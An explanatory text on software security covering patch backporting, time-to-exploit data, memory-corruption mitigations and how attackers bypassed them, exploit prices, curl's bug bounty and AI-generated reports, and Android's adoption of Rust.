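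Sometimes the fix never reaches the release that people use. Developers work on a main version of the code and have to copy each security fix into the releases they still support, which is called backporting. Roi Nisimi of the company Orca Security searched for fixes that developers had made in the main version but not in the latest release. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he gave a rough estimate of thousands of results. He explained, plausibly, that backporting is mostly manual work, that only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and that small teams neglect it. In most cases the developers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Their notes often cited its public advisory number, which made the gaps easy for him to find and would make them just as easy for an attacker to find.

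Commercial software has the same gap when support ends. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) explains that ordinary Windows XP users had not received the March patch because the company no longer gave that version mainstream support. Microsoft released the patch to them after the outbreak, a step it called "highly unusual".

### How a patch helps attackers

A patch shows what was wrong with the old version. In the user-name program, for example, the added length check shows where the overflow was. If a program is sold without source code, attackers can compare the compiled files from before and after the patch, though this takes more skill. They often have little to read, since the median security fix in Li and Paxson's data changed 7 lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes.

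Rescorla's argument against reporting flaws includes the harm done when attackers study a patch and then attack machines that don't have it yet. WannaCry also hit unpatched machines, but it is mostly not an example of this harm, because its makers used a leaked exploit and did not need to study the patch. If Microsoft had not released a patch in March, the April leak would have exposed every affected machine, and no one would have had a fix to install.

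Attackers have become much faster since then. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. Attackers began exploiting serious vulnerabilities an average of three days after disclosure, and 71 percent of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked started within the first week. Of the 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities, 34 required no login or user action, as with the flaw behind WannaCry.

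An earlier Rapid7 report instead measured the time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing in the KEV catalog, the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in real attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The mean is much higher because attackers start exploiting some vulnerabilities long after publication. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

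These numbers all come from one company, which sells protection against such attacks. They also cover only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, so they don't show how likely a new flaw is to lead to an attack. But even if the true figure is twice the reported three days, it is a problem for anyone who patches on a schedule. If patches come out at random times, an owner who installs them once a month will still be exposed three days after release in about nine cases out of ten.

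Waiting two weeks to see whether a patch breaks anything was a reasonable policy when attackers took a month or two to exploit a flaw. The delay may now be more dangerous than the patch, but rushing also has risks, and some people blamed outages in November 2026 on it.

### Automatic updates

Browser makers stopped relying on users to install updates. Google's Chrome has downloaded its own updates in the background since 2008 and switches to the new version when the user restarts it. Windows had a similar option by 2017, and Microsoft said customers who had it turned on were already protected against WannaCry.

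Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, so it can offer a fix for every supported model at once. Android fixes often have to pass through the phone's manufacturer, which adapts them to its own models but stops after some years. An old Android phone can therefore end up like a Windows XP machine, never receiving a fix that already exists.

Automatic updating reduces harm by shortening the time in which an exploit for a known flaw is useful. It also makes attacks harder, since an attacker who wants to keep breaking into updated machines needs a steady supply of new flaws. It doesn't reduce the number of flaws that programmers write or that remain undiscovered.

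A harmful update also spreads faster when nobody has to approve it. In July 2024 a faulty automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows machines. Software makers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of users first and watching for problems, but this leaves everyone else exposed for longer to the flaws the update fixes. Some machines are poorly suited to automatic updates, such as a medical scanner that has to work when a patient is inside it.

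### Hosted models and released weights

Many AI models run only on computers their maker controls, and people use them over the internet. If the maker retrains such a model or adds a filter, it can apply the change to everyone's next request. This largely removes the delay that let WannaCry spread, because users have nothing to install and the maker has no older releases to fix unless it chooses to keep offering them. The change can still be incomplete or break something else.

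Other makers publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The maker can publish better weights later but cannot alter or recall the copies people already have.

Those copies resemble the unpatched computers of 2017, except that the hospitals running those computers were victims of the flaw and had good reason to want it fixed. Some people who download a model want the harmful behavior that its maker is trying to remove, and they will keep the old weights however quickly the maker publishes new ones.

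## Defenses against memory corruption and the attacks that followed them

A mitigation can protect a machine before its owner installs a patch. Since 1998, engineers have added a series of mitigations to C and C++ programs, and attackers have found a way around each one. Browsers and phones have still become much harder to attack, though it is difficult to say by how much.

In 2013 Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, in *SoK*, divided memory-corruption attacks into stages and asked which stage each defense blocks. An attack that takes over a program goes roughly like this:

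1. A bug lets the attacker misdirect a pointer, which is a stored memory address, so that it points outside its proper data or at data the program has already released.
2. The program reads or writes through the bad pointer.
3. The write changes something that controls what runs next, such as a return address.
4. The new value has to be the address of code that is useful to the attacker, so the attacker has to know where that code is.
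5. The program jumps to the altered address.
6. The code at that address runs.

Memory-safe languages aim to block the first two stages, which would stop every attack of this kind. Most mitigations block a later stage, which takes less effort, but an attacker may be able to reach the same goal without going through that stage.

### Canaries and non-executable memory

StackGuard, a 1998 tool, was designed to stop overflows like the one in the user-name program. It placed a random number, called a canary, just before the return address and made the program check the canary before each return. An overflow that reaches the return address also overwrites the canary, so the check fails and the program halts.

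Canaries work if the attacker has to write through memory in one continuous run and doesn't know the canary's value. Later attackers used bugs that write directly to a chosen location, or read the canary out of memory first. Others altered stored addresses other than the return address. Szekeres and colleagues list six exploits from 2011 and 2012, and canaries stopped none of them because all six altered these other addresses. Canaries still stop the textbook attack, and compilers still add them because they slow a program by less than 1 percent and require no changes to its source code.

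Non-executable memory, which Multics had decades earlier, reached ordinary PCs in the early 2000s. The defense depends on attackers having to supply their own instructions. Modern processors enforce it with almost no slowdown, but browsers need an exception because they compile web page scripts into machine code as they run.

Attackers already knew how to make a program jump to one of its own routines instead, usually in the standard C library, but they could only call whole routines. Shacham (2007), in *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone*, removed that limit with a technique he called "every bit as powerful as code injection". It uses short runs of instructions in the existing code, each ending in a "return". An attacker who controls the list of return addresses can make the program execute these fragments in any order. The fragments Shacham found were enough to perform any computation.

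Shacham relied on the variable length of instructions on the x86 processors in most PCs. A processor that starts reading in the middle of one instruction executes a different one, so a program contains many usable fragments that no programmer wrote. In *Return-Oriented Programming*, Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues extended the method to other kinds of processors, showing that it did not depend on variable-length instructions. In a 2008 talk with the same main title, Buchanan, Roemer and Savage identified the mistaken assumption that keeping out malicious code would also keep out malicious computation.

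### Hiding addresses and checking jumps

An attacker who reuses a program's existing code has to know where it is in memory. Address randomization, which dates from 2001, puts the parts of a program at different places in memory each time it starts. Some servers, however, restart with the same layout after a crash, which lets an attacker keep guessing. At 100 guesses a second, trying 65,536 possible positions takes 11 minutes, and trying 268 million takes a month. Older 32-bit machines had too little address space for randomization to resist this kind of guessing, but newer 64-bit machines have plenty.

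An attacker doesn't need to guess addresses if the program reveals one. The system usually moves each block of code as a whole, so one leaked address can reveal the position of everything else in the block. All six exploits listed by Szekeres and colleagues used such a leak and then reused existing code. In five of them, the victim's software was running a script supplied by the attacker, which could read the leaked address and adjust the attack as it ran.

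Control-flow integrity, proposed in 2005, does not depend on secret addresses. Before the program jumps to a stored address, it checks that the address is on a list of destinations that the source code allows. The lists are often loose because many places in a program may call the same routine, and the check lets the routine return to any of them. A shadow stack checks returns more strictly by keeping a second copy of each return address and comparing the two.

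These checks can catch only attacks that make the program jump somewhere it should not. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no value recording whether the user is an administrator. An overflow that changes "no" to "yes" gives the attacker an administrator's powers, and every jump the program makes afterward is legitimate. Szekeres and colleagues call this a data-only attack.

They also compared how much various defenses slowed programs down, mostly using figures from the developers of each tool:

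| Defense | Average slowdown | Worst case | In wide use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomization, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomization, whole program (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Full memory safety added to existing C code | 116% | 300% | No |

Szekeres and colleagues concluded that defenses that slow programs by more than about 10 percent are rarely adopted, and some people in industry put the limit at 5 percent. Compatibility also mattered. One tool, WIT, stopped most kinds of attack with an average slowdown of about 10 percent, but protected programs did not work properly with unmodified libraries, and no vendor adopted it. The defenses on most people's machines were therefore the ones that slowed programs little, and attackers had already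 learned to get around them.

Hardware can perform strong checks with little overhead. In 2018 Apple shipped a phone processor that attaches a cryptographic signature to certain stored addresses and checks it before using them, which makes addresses much harder to forge. Szekeres and colleagues had been too pessimistic when they considered new hardware features unrealistic and left them out of their comparison.

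### Sandboxes

A sandbox is meant to limit the damage an attacker can do after taking over a program. Chrome, for example, handles web pages in separate processes with very few permissions. An attacker who controls one of these processes still needs another flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

The sandbox depends on the operating system and drivers around it, and recent attackers have targeted those. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days used in attacks in 2025, examined several escapes from browser sandboxes. Each exploited a particular operating system or piece of hardware rather than a general weakness in the sandbox. One chain on Android phones needed three flaws, in Chrome's page-handling process, a graphics library and a graphics driver.

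### Memory tagging and Apple's version of it

Memory tagging acts at the second stage, when the program uses the bad pointer. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published a specification for it in 2019. Each block of memory gets a small secret number, its tag, and pointers to the block carry the same tag. Whenever the program uses a pointer, the processor compares the two tags and stops the program if they differ. Neighboring blocks get different tags, which catches an overflow from one into the next. A block also gets a new tag when the program reuses it, so an old pointer's tag should no longer match.

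Arm's memory tags have 16 possible values, so a blind guess succeeds about one time in 16. A wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record. An attacker who needs three correct guesses in a row would succeed about once in 4,000 attempts.

Tagging fails if attackers can learn the tags, and researchers showed that this was possible on Google's Pixel phones by measuring small timing differences. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) describes a five-year effort to build a stronger version, known as MIE. Apple found weaknesses in Arm's original design, such as leaving some memory unchecked, and worked with Arm on a revision. It also added measures to keep the tags secret, including from Spectre-type leaks, and combined tagging with allocators, the routines that hand out memory, which keep different kinds of data apart. MIE has been on by default since the iPhone 17, where it protects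 the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes. Android has also benefited from a hardened allocator, which contained a near miss.

Apple's attack team tried to adapt real exploit chains to get past MIE and could not rebuild any of them, even with new bugs swapped in. Apple was testing its own product, though it used attacks that had worked against real phones. Apple acknowledges that MIE can miss an overflow within a single block of memory. For example, if a block holds both a user's name and the administrator setting, both have the same tag, so an overflow from one into the other passes the check. Apple calls such flaws extremely rare.

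The security company Calif had a working exploit against MIE on a Mac within eight months. It found the bugs on April 25, 2026, and finished the exploit by May 1, with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model. The exploit combines two vulnerabilities in a data-only attack. It gives full control of the machine to someone who already has an ordinary user account on it, so a remote attacker would first need another way to gain access. Calif reported that the model found the bugs quickly because they were of familiar kinds, but that bypassing MIE also took human expertise.

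In October, Calif's *iPhone* (2026) presented attacks on the iPhone through the messaging apps Signal and iMessage. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reported that researchers had got past MIE and that Apple had responded with an update. In November, MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026) described a Calif video of a compromised iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, a hardened setting for people at high risk. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) reported that Calif had still released no technical details five days after the video came out.

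Memory corruption can therefore still do harm despite MIE, and Apple never claimed otherwise. But these results do not show that MIE was a waste, because typical attackers are not specialists working with one of the strongest AI models of the time.

### What exploit prices can show

Some brokers buy exploits, resell them to governments and publish what they will pay. If mitigations work, exploits should become more expensive. The figures below come from SecurityWeek, ForkLog and an anonymous compilation, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026):

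| Year | Price | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $60,000 to $120,000 for a Windows exploit | Magazine estimate |
| 2016 | $900,000 to open one iPhone for the FBI | Press report of a payment |
| 2019 | Up to $2.5 million for Android | Offer from the broker Zerodium |
| 2023 | Up to $20 million for a phone | Offer from the broker Operation Zero |
| 2026 | Up to $7 million for an iPhone, $5 million for Android | Offer from the broker Crowdfense |

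These prices are hard to compare because they are for different products, and only the $900,000 is a confirmed payment by the compilation's own standard. The $20 million offer may never have led to a sale. The fairest comparison is between two offers from the same broker, Crowdfense, whose maximum rose from $3 million to $7 million. Even that may exaggerate the change. In 2023 the head of Operation Zero said that Crowdfense and Zerodium were probably already paying more than their public lists showed, so part of the rise could be a late update to Crowdfense's list.

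Prices also depend on demand. If more governments want to read people's phones, phone exploits will cost more even if they are no harder to make. Comparing the prices of different products at the same time helps a little to separate demand from difficulty. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* surveyed price lists in early 2026 and noted that exploits for edge devices, such as the firewalls and routers at the border of a company's network, sell for much less than others. Spies clearly want them, since Charrier and colleagues found that state espionage groups used just over half of their attributed zero-days against edge devices and security equipment. Because these exploits are cheap despite that demand, they are probably easy to make. Phone exploits are probably expensive in part because they are hard to make, though price lists can't isolate the effect of any one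 mitigation.

### How many flaws an attacker needs

Without mitigations, an attacker can take over the user-name program with the overflow alone. Taking full control of a modern phone usually requires a chain of flaws, such as one to enter an app, one to escape the sandbox and one to take over the operating system. In 2022 Google paid $605,000 for an Android chain of five flaws.

There is little evidence that exploit chains are still getting longer. According to Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks*, an early chain used by the commercial spyware Pegasus, exposed by researchers in 2016, already had three memory flaws. Charrier and colleagues report that several chains found in 2025 had three or more. The number of flaws also doesn't show how hard each one was to find, and some attackers now use fewer because they settle for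 the contents of a single app.

Longer exploit chains break more easily. Suppose each flaw has a 20 percent chance of being patched in a given year, independently of the others. An exploit that uses one flaw then has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year, while a chain of three has about a 51 percent chance (0.8³) and a chain of five about 33 percent (0.8⁵). But an attacker with spare flaws can replace a patched one, so the length of any chain is less encouraging than Apple's failed attempt to repair the old chains by swapping in new bugs.

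### Zero-days in real attacks

Google's counts of zero-days used in attacks show no decline. Charrier and colleagues list 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, and the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. Google revises these counts as investigators discover old attacks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's earlier figures of 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024, so the 2025 figure will probably rise too.

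The total number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of whether mitigations work. It includes only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed, and it counts a flaw used against one journalist the same as a flaw used against a thousand companies. It can also rise because defenses improve, since attackers may then have to combine several flaws in one attack. Five attacks add five to the total if each needs one flaw, but 15 if each needs three different flaws. Charrier and colleagues think longer chains of flaws are one reason the number for mobile operating systems rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025.

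Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the zero-days in 2025, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that hardening browsers has worked, but add that attackers have become better at hiding, which would also lower the count. Products sold to businesses made up a record 48 percent. Only about 35 percent of the zero-days involved memory corruption. Many of the others let attackers insert commands into input or bypass a login check, which the mitigations for C programs aren't designed to stop. Some attackers have probably moved to easier targets, so better-protected browsers don't necessarily mean fewer break-ins overall.

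### Who can still attack

Companies that sell spyware to governments can still afford phone exploits. In 2025, for the first time since it began keeping track, Google attributed more zero-days to these companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Groups linked to China used at least 10, and financially motivated criminals used nine. But investigators had attributed fewer than half of the year's zero-days to anyone, according to SecurityWeek, so these figures are incomplete.

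The victims include ordinary citizens whom a government wants to watch. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) describes an infection through iMessage in December 2025 and January 2026 that required no action by the phone's owner. Independent experts can also break into current phones. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* that exploits for Google's Pixel 10 earned $560,000 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in October 2026.

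Even a state may prefer an easier method than a zero-day exploit. *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the Russian group APT29 attacked phones through compromised websites using flaws that already had patches. The group may have been saving its zero-days for more valuable targets, but this campaign did not affect phones with the latest updates.

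### Whether an arms race means no progress

These defenses made breaking in harder, although attackers still found a way past each one. Szekeres and colleagues observed that pundits had repeatedly declared memory corruption solved, only for new attacks to prove them wrong. But breaking into a fully updated phone is harder now than exploiting an overflow was in 1998. It usually takes several flaws, a way around the tags or secret addresses, and specialists who know how to combine them. This keeps out most criminals, though it does little to protect a dissident whose government can pay for such an attack.

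The gain can also shrink without any change to the phone. Copying an exploit costs almost nothing, even if developing it cost millions, and AI is making new ones cheaper to write. In September 2025 Apple wrote that no widespread malware attack on iPhones had ever succeeded. By March 2026 researchers had reported two exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword, which the security company iVerify says attackers used against iPhone owners on a mass scale. A reader's comment under Schneier's *DarkSword Malware* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that parts of Coruna came from a US defense contractor that sells exploits to the American government and its allies.

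Calif had good reason to play down MIE, but it cites Apple's finding that MIE disrupts both exploit kits. People with an iPhone 17 therefore had some protection against leaked government-grade exploits before they installed a patch, while people with older iPhones had to rely on updates.

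## Bug bounties at curl and the browser makers

Mitigations give some protection against flaws that nobody has reported yet. Bug bounties help software makers learn about those flaws by offering money to outsiders who find a vulnerability and report it privately. Google and Mozilla have long paid for flaws in their browsers. The curl project has an unusually full public record of its bounty. Its software is a free tool and code library that moves data over the internet and runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. The bounty started in April 2019 and ended on February 1, 2026. Within months of ending it, the project was getting more good reports than it ever had while paying for them.

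### How a bounty works

The maker first publishes the scope, which lists what qualifies. curl's covered its source code but not its website. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads it, and Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes what happened to a report from then on:

1. The reporter submitted it through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs. Only the reporter and curl's security team could read it.
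2. The team of seven triaged it, which means they decided whether it described a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or nothing wrong at all. This took anywhere from hours to several days.
3. If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter agreed on a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and wrote a patch.
4. An embargo followed, in which everyone involved kept quiet until the next release, at most eight weeks away. Patches for low and medium flaws went into the public code early, with no mention of security. Patches for worse flaws went in about 48 hours before the release.
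5. About a week ahead, the team warned the makers of operating systems that include curl.
6. On release day the team published the new version, an advisory and the original report.
7. The reporter could then claim money from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that pays rewards for flaws in open-source software.

In late 2024 the fund paid roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg.

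The economic case for bounties is that a company pays only for results, whereas it pays an employee whether or not they find anything. A bounty also attracts people who search in different ways. Some of curl's successful reporters wrote their own fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs. Others looked for gaps in earlier fixes.

### Early evidence from browsers and HackerOne

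Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined about three years of payments at Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 vulnerabilities, an average of about $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190, at a flat $3,000 each. These reports accounted for 28 percent of the vulnerabilities patched in Chrome during that time and 24 percent of those patched in Firefox.

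Rewards cost Google an average of $485 a day and Mozilla $658. Network Computing quotes the researchers' estimate that one developer on a browser security team cost about $500 a day. To match the Chrome bounty, one extra employee would have had to find about 167 vulnerabilities a year. This comparison favors bounties, but it leaves out the hours that Google's and Mozilla's staff spent separating good reports from bad ones. That work later became the main burden at curl.

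Rewards have grown since then. Mozilla's *Firefox Bug Bounty Rewards*, which lists recipients into 2026, reports over $4 million paid in total, though this includes payments for flaws in Mozilla's websites and other products. Google raised its rewards substantially in 2024.

Finifter and colleagues also found that most people who earned a reward earned only one. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, offered an explanation based on 35 public programs on HackerOne. They estimated how the payoff changes as one person keeps searching the same program. The chance of reaching a *k*-th find falls as *k*^(−1.85), while the total reward rises as *k*^1.40. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to

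*k*^(−0.45).

By the tenth find, the payoff is down to about a third of its starting value. If the same person searches many programs, the exponent becomes +0.19, so the payoff rises slowly. Maillart and colleagues think each searcher has a particular set of skills, finds the flaws that suit them and then does better elsewhere. They advise companies to focus on recruiting newcomers rather than keeping people who have already done well.

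They also found that the number of flaws found grows as *h*^1.10, where *h* is the number of searchers, so ten times as many people find about 12.6 times as many flaws. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the data came from payments and probably omit people who searched and found nothing. A program with many flaws may also attract more people, which would produce the same pattern even if extra searchers added little.

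The weekly rate of discoveries fell with a program's age *t* as 1/*t*^0.4, so a program ten times as old produced about 40 percent as many finds per week. Anderson's model of software testing predicts 10 percent. People also left for newer programs, so the decline doesn't show that bugs were running out. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports a month at every existing program.

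The advice to favor newcomers fits curl badly, because a bounty program can depend heavily on a few reporters who return. By late 2024, 27 people had earned 69 rewards from curl. Nineteen of them had earned just one, as the theory predicts, but Harry Sintonen had earned 25, and the top five together had earned 44. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that sells code reviews and so competes with bounties, found a similar pattern in older data. Facebook's top seven reporters had found 274 bugs between them, yet averaged only $34,255 a year.

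### What bounties don't pay for

Bounty programs normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so anyone who finds it a day later earns nothing. Exploit buyers can offer far more, up to $7 million for an iPhone attack, though a single curl flaw would sell for much less.

Bounties reward people for finding individual flaws, not for making a whole kind of flaw harder to write. curl's developers did some of that work themselves. After several mistakes with memory, they moved the handling of growing buffers into one well-tested set of routines and made the library reject any input string over eight megabytes. Both changes left bounty hunters with fewer flaws to find.

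If Maillart and colleagues are right that each searcher finds flaws others would miss, a varied crowd finds more flaws, but each one is less likely to be a flaw that an attacker was about to use, as in Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian.

### False reports at curl

Stenberg has published counts of curl's reports since the start. Dividing the time by the number of reports gives the average gap between them:

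| Period | Reports | Hours between reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, from April 2019 | 112 | 78 | 5% |
| Next four and a half years | 365 | about 108 | 18% |
| First half of 2025 | about 2 a week | about 84 | about 5% |
| Spring 2026, with no bounty | more than 1 a day | under 24 | 15% to 16% |

In the program's first year, long before chatbots could write a convincing report, the share of real vulnerabilities was as low as in 2025. About 80 percent of those early reports were out of scope. Many people, for example, reported that anyone could edit the project's wiki. The team could dismiss such reports in minutes, and the program settled down. In 2024 Stenberg called it an undisputed success.

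False reports written by AI take much longer to dismiss. One example in Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a function that did not exist, a crash that never happened and a made-up debugging session to prove it. Somebody has to check such claims before rejecting them. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were "AI slop" of this kind. He suspected AI had also misled many of the other reporters.

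Three or four members of the team each spent half an hour to three hours on every report, and some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. Each report therefore took at least 1.5 hours of work in total. At that minimum, the team spends 30 hours per real vulnerability when 5 percent of reports are real, and about 10 hours when 15 percent are.

Sending a bad report can take far less time than reviewing one. In a hypothetical example, someone with no expertise has a chatbot write 100 reports at five minutes each, and one happens to describe a real flaw worth $500. The sender has earned $60 an hour, while the team has spent at least 150 hours on the batch. HackerOne lowers the reputation of people who send bad reports, but a new account is free. Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit a report but decided against it because handling international payments is a burden and a fee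 would deter some people with real findings.

curl's bug bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time it ended. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Money was probably only part of the cause. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, had no meaningful rise in reports over the same year. Reports to curl dropped sharply in February, but the project had also moved from HackerOne to GitHub, so some senders may not have known where to submit them. Stenberg (2026) raised that possibility in *curl security moves again*, which announced a return to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

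### Good reports in large numbers

Reports sent from March onward were mostly accurate, and almost all the people who sent them had used AI. A Google group had already used AI to find a real flaw in August 2025, while the team was still rejecting invented ones. The next month, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, mostly found with an AI tool called ZeroPath, and the team made about 50 fixes based on it. Stenberg wrote later in 2026 that false reports had practically disappeared.

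Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. In *Daniel's week, May 18, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) compared the 18 reports the team received on one day that month to two months' worth two years earlier. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and many other projects told him they saw the same trend.

curl had published 188 vulnerabilities by May 2026, after almost thirty years. The next two releases fixed 27 more, and when the team prepared the October release it had another 22 waiting. This is not evidence that the code got worse, since people were searching much harder. It does count against the idea that years of bounties, fuzzing and audits had nearly emptied the pool. Someone suggested to Stenberg that discoveries might level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing. He is waiting to see, and notes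 that the tools are still improving and that the developers keep adding flaws along with fixes and new features.

Most of the flaws were minor. In October, curl published its first high-severity vulnerability in three years, CVE-2026-92392, which a researcher at Anthropic had found with the company's new scanning tool. After a failed upload, curl could keep using memory it had already released, and a malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and run code on the user's machine. Stenberg thinks a crash is more likely, because a working attack needs many conditions to hold at once. Still, the find weakens a judgment he made in May, when a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model turned up one low-severity flaw and he called the excitement about that model mostly marketing.

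curl's experience suggests that the bounty had mainly paid people for the tedious work of searching. Once AI did most of that work, people sent good reports without being paid. But curl is famous, and a company with a new scanner gains publicity by finding flaws in it. An obscure project may still need to offer money.

AI has also made duplicate reports more common, because several people run the same tools and find the same flaw. Stenberg's slides list these duplicates, which waste the team's time, as a new burden. The overlap partly helps users, though. Attackers can run the same tools, so a patch is more likely to remove a flaw they would have found.

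### Deciding what counts as a vulnerability

AI tools are good at finding bugs but much worse at judging which ones matter for security. The Mythos scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after several hours of work the curl team agreed with one. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five of 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities, and that another 36 were real bugs with no security impact. Nearly all of the scanner's findings were therefore useful, but someone who knew curl still had to sort them.

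This sorting now limits how fast the project can work. According to Stenberg's slides, it takes hours to days per report, and better reports take longer, while the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. The slides also quote Contrast Security on a scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, and reviewing them for half an hour each would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much. Contrast sells security tools, so its example may be extreme.

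Deciding whether a bug counts as a vulnerability can take months. In December 2025 curl fixed a bug in how it checked a website's certificate. The bug mattered only if the address began with a dot, which the team thought too unlikely to make it a vulnerability. In February the reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVEs. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and ruled in curl's favor on June 24, more than six months after the fix.

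The curl team can't save time by ignoring minor flaws, because someone else can then assign the CVE. Each CVE also creates work for security teams everywhere, who have to check whether their copies of curl are affected.

In July 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg reported no emergencies, and no company bought a support contract to get around the pause. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. The lack of reported emergencies is weak evidence that the pause was safe, because victims may not notice an attack or trace it to curl.

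The pause didn't solve the problem. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low and medium flaws publicly on GitHub, and keeps only more serious ones private. The team hopes outsiders will help judge reports and check patches. Their help could be useful because whenever curl announces a fix, many people now use AI to look for gaps in it or similar mistakes, which are better found before the release. But attackers can now read about each minor flaw weeks before users can install a new version. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time, and says the project sees no way to avoid it.

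## Android's move to memory-safe languages

curl's bounty paid people to find flaws that programmers had already written. Google's Android team tried to get programmers to write fewer of them. From about 2019 it moved new development into languages that rule out most memory corruption, and it left most of the old C and C++ in place. Memory-safety flaws, meaning vulnerabilities that come from memory corruption, made up 76 percent of Android's total in 2019 and less than 20 percent in 2025.

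Memory-safety bugs usually make up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities in big C and C++ programs, a share that Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) treats as the industry norm. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a US government agency that put the share at two thirds. Both figures apply only to software written in memory-unsafe languages.

### How Rust prevents memory corruption

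Java and Kotlin, the usual languages for Android apps, are memory-safe, but they give programmers too little control over memory to write the lowest layers of an operating system. Rust gives about as much control as C++ and does most of its safety checks before the program runs. Google announced in 2021 that it would support Rust for building Android itself.

In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, and the program releases the memory when the owner goes away. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through a reference. At any moment there can be many borrowers who only read or a single one who writes, and no reference may outlast the data. This short program breaks the borrowing rule:

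```rust
let mut names = vec![String::from("Ada"), String::from("Grace")];
let first = &names[0];              // borrow the first name
names.push(String::from("Alan"));   // add a third name to the list
println!("{}", first);              // print the borrowed name
```

If the list has no room for a third name, the program copies the list to a larger area of memory and releases the old one, but `first` still points to the old one. The last line would then read released memory, an error known as use-after-free. A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent program, but Rust's compiler rejects this one because the third line writes to the list while `first` is still borrowing from it. If the programmer prints the name before adding to the list, the borrow ends before the write and the program compiles.

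The length of a user's name isn't known when the program is compiled, so Rust checks for overflows while the program runs. It compares each position with the length of the data and stops the program if the position is outside the data. An attacker who types a 100-letter name might crash the program but can't overwrite a return address.

*Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) points out that these rules sometimes make the compiler reject a safe program.

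### What unsafe blocks still allow

Some code can't follow Rust's rules. A driver has to write to addresses fixed by the hardware, and Rust programs often call old C routines that the Rust compiler can't check. Programmers put such code in a block marked `unsafe`, where they can call C functions and use raw pointers, which are memory addresses that the compiler doesn't guarantee are valid. Most of Rust's other checks still apply there.

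*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that about 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Android has roughly five million lines of Rust, so reviewers have about 200,000 lines to study most closely. A mistake in one of these blocks can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so marking them as unsafe helps people find the cause but doesn't contain the damage.

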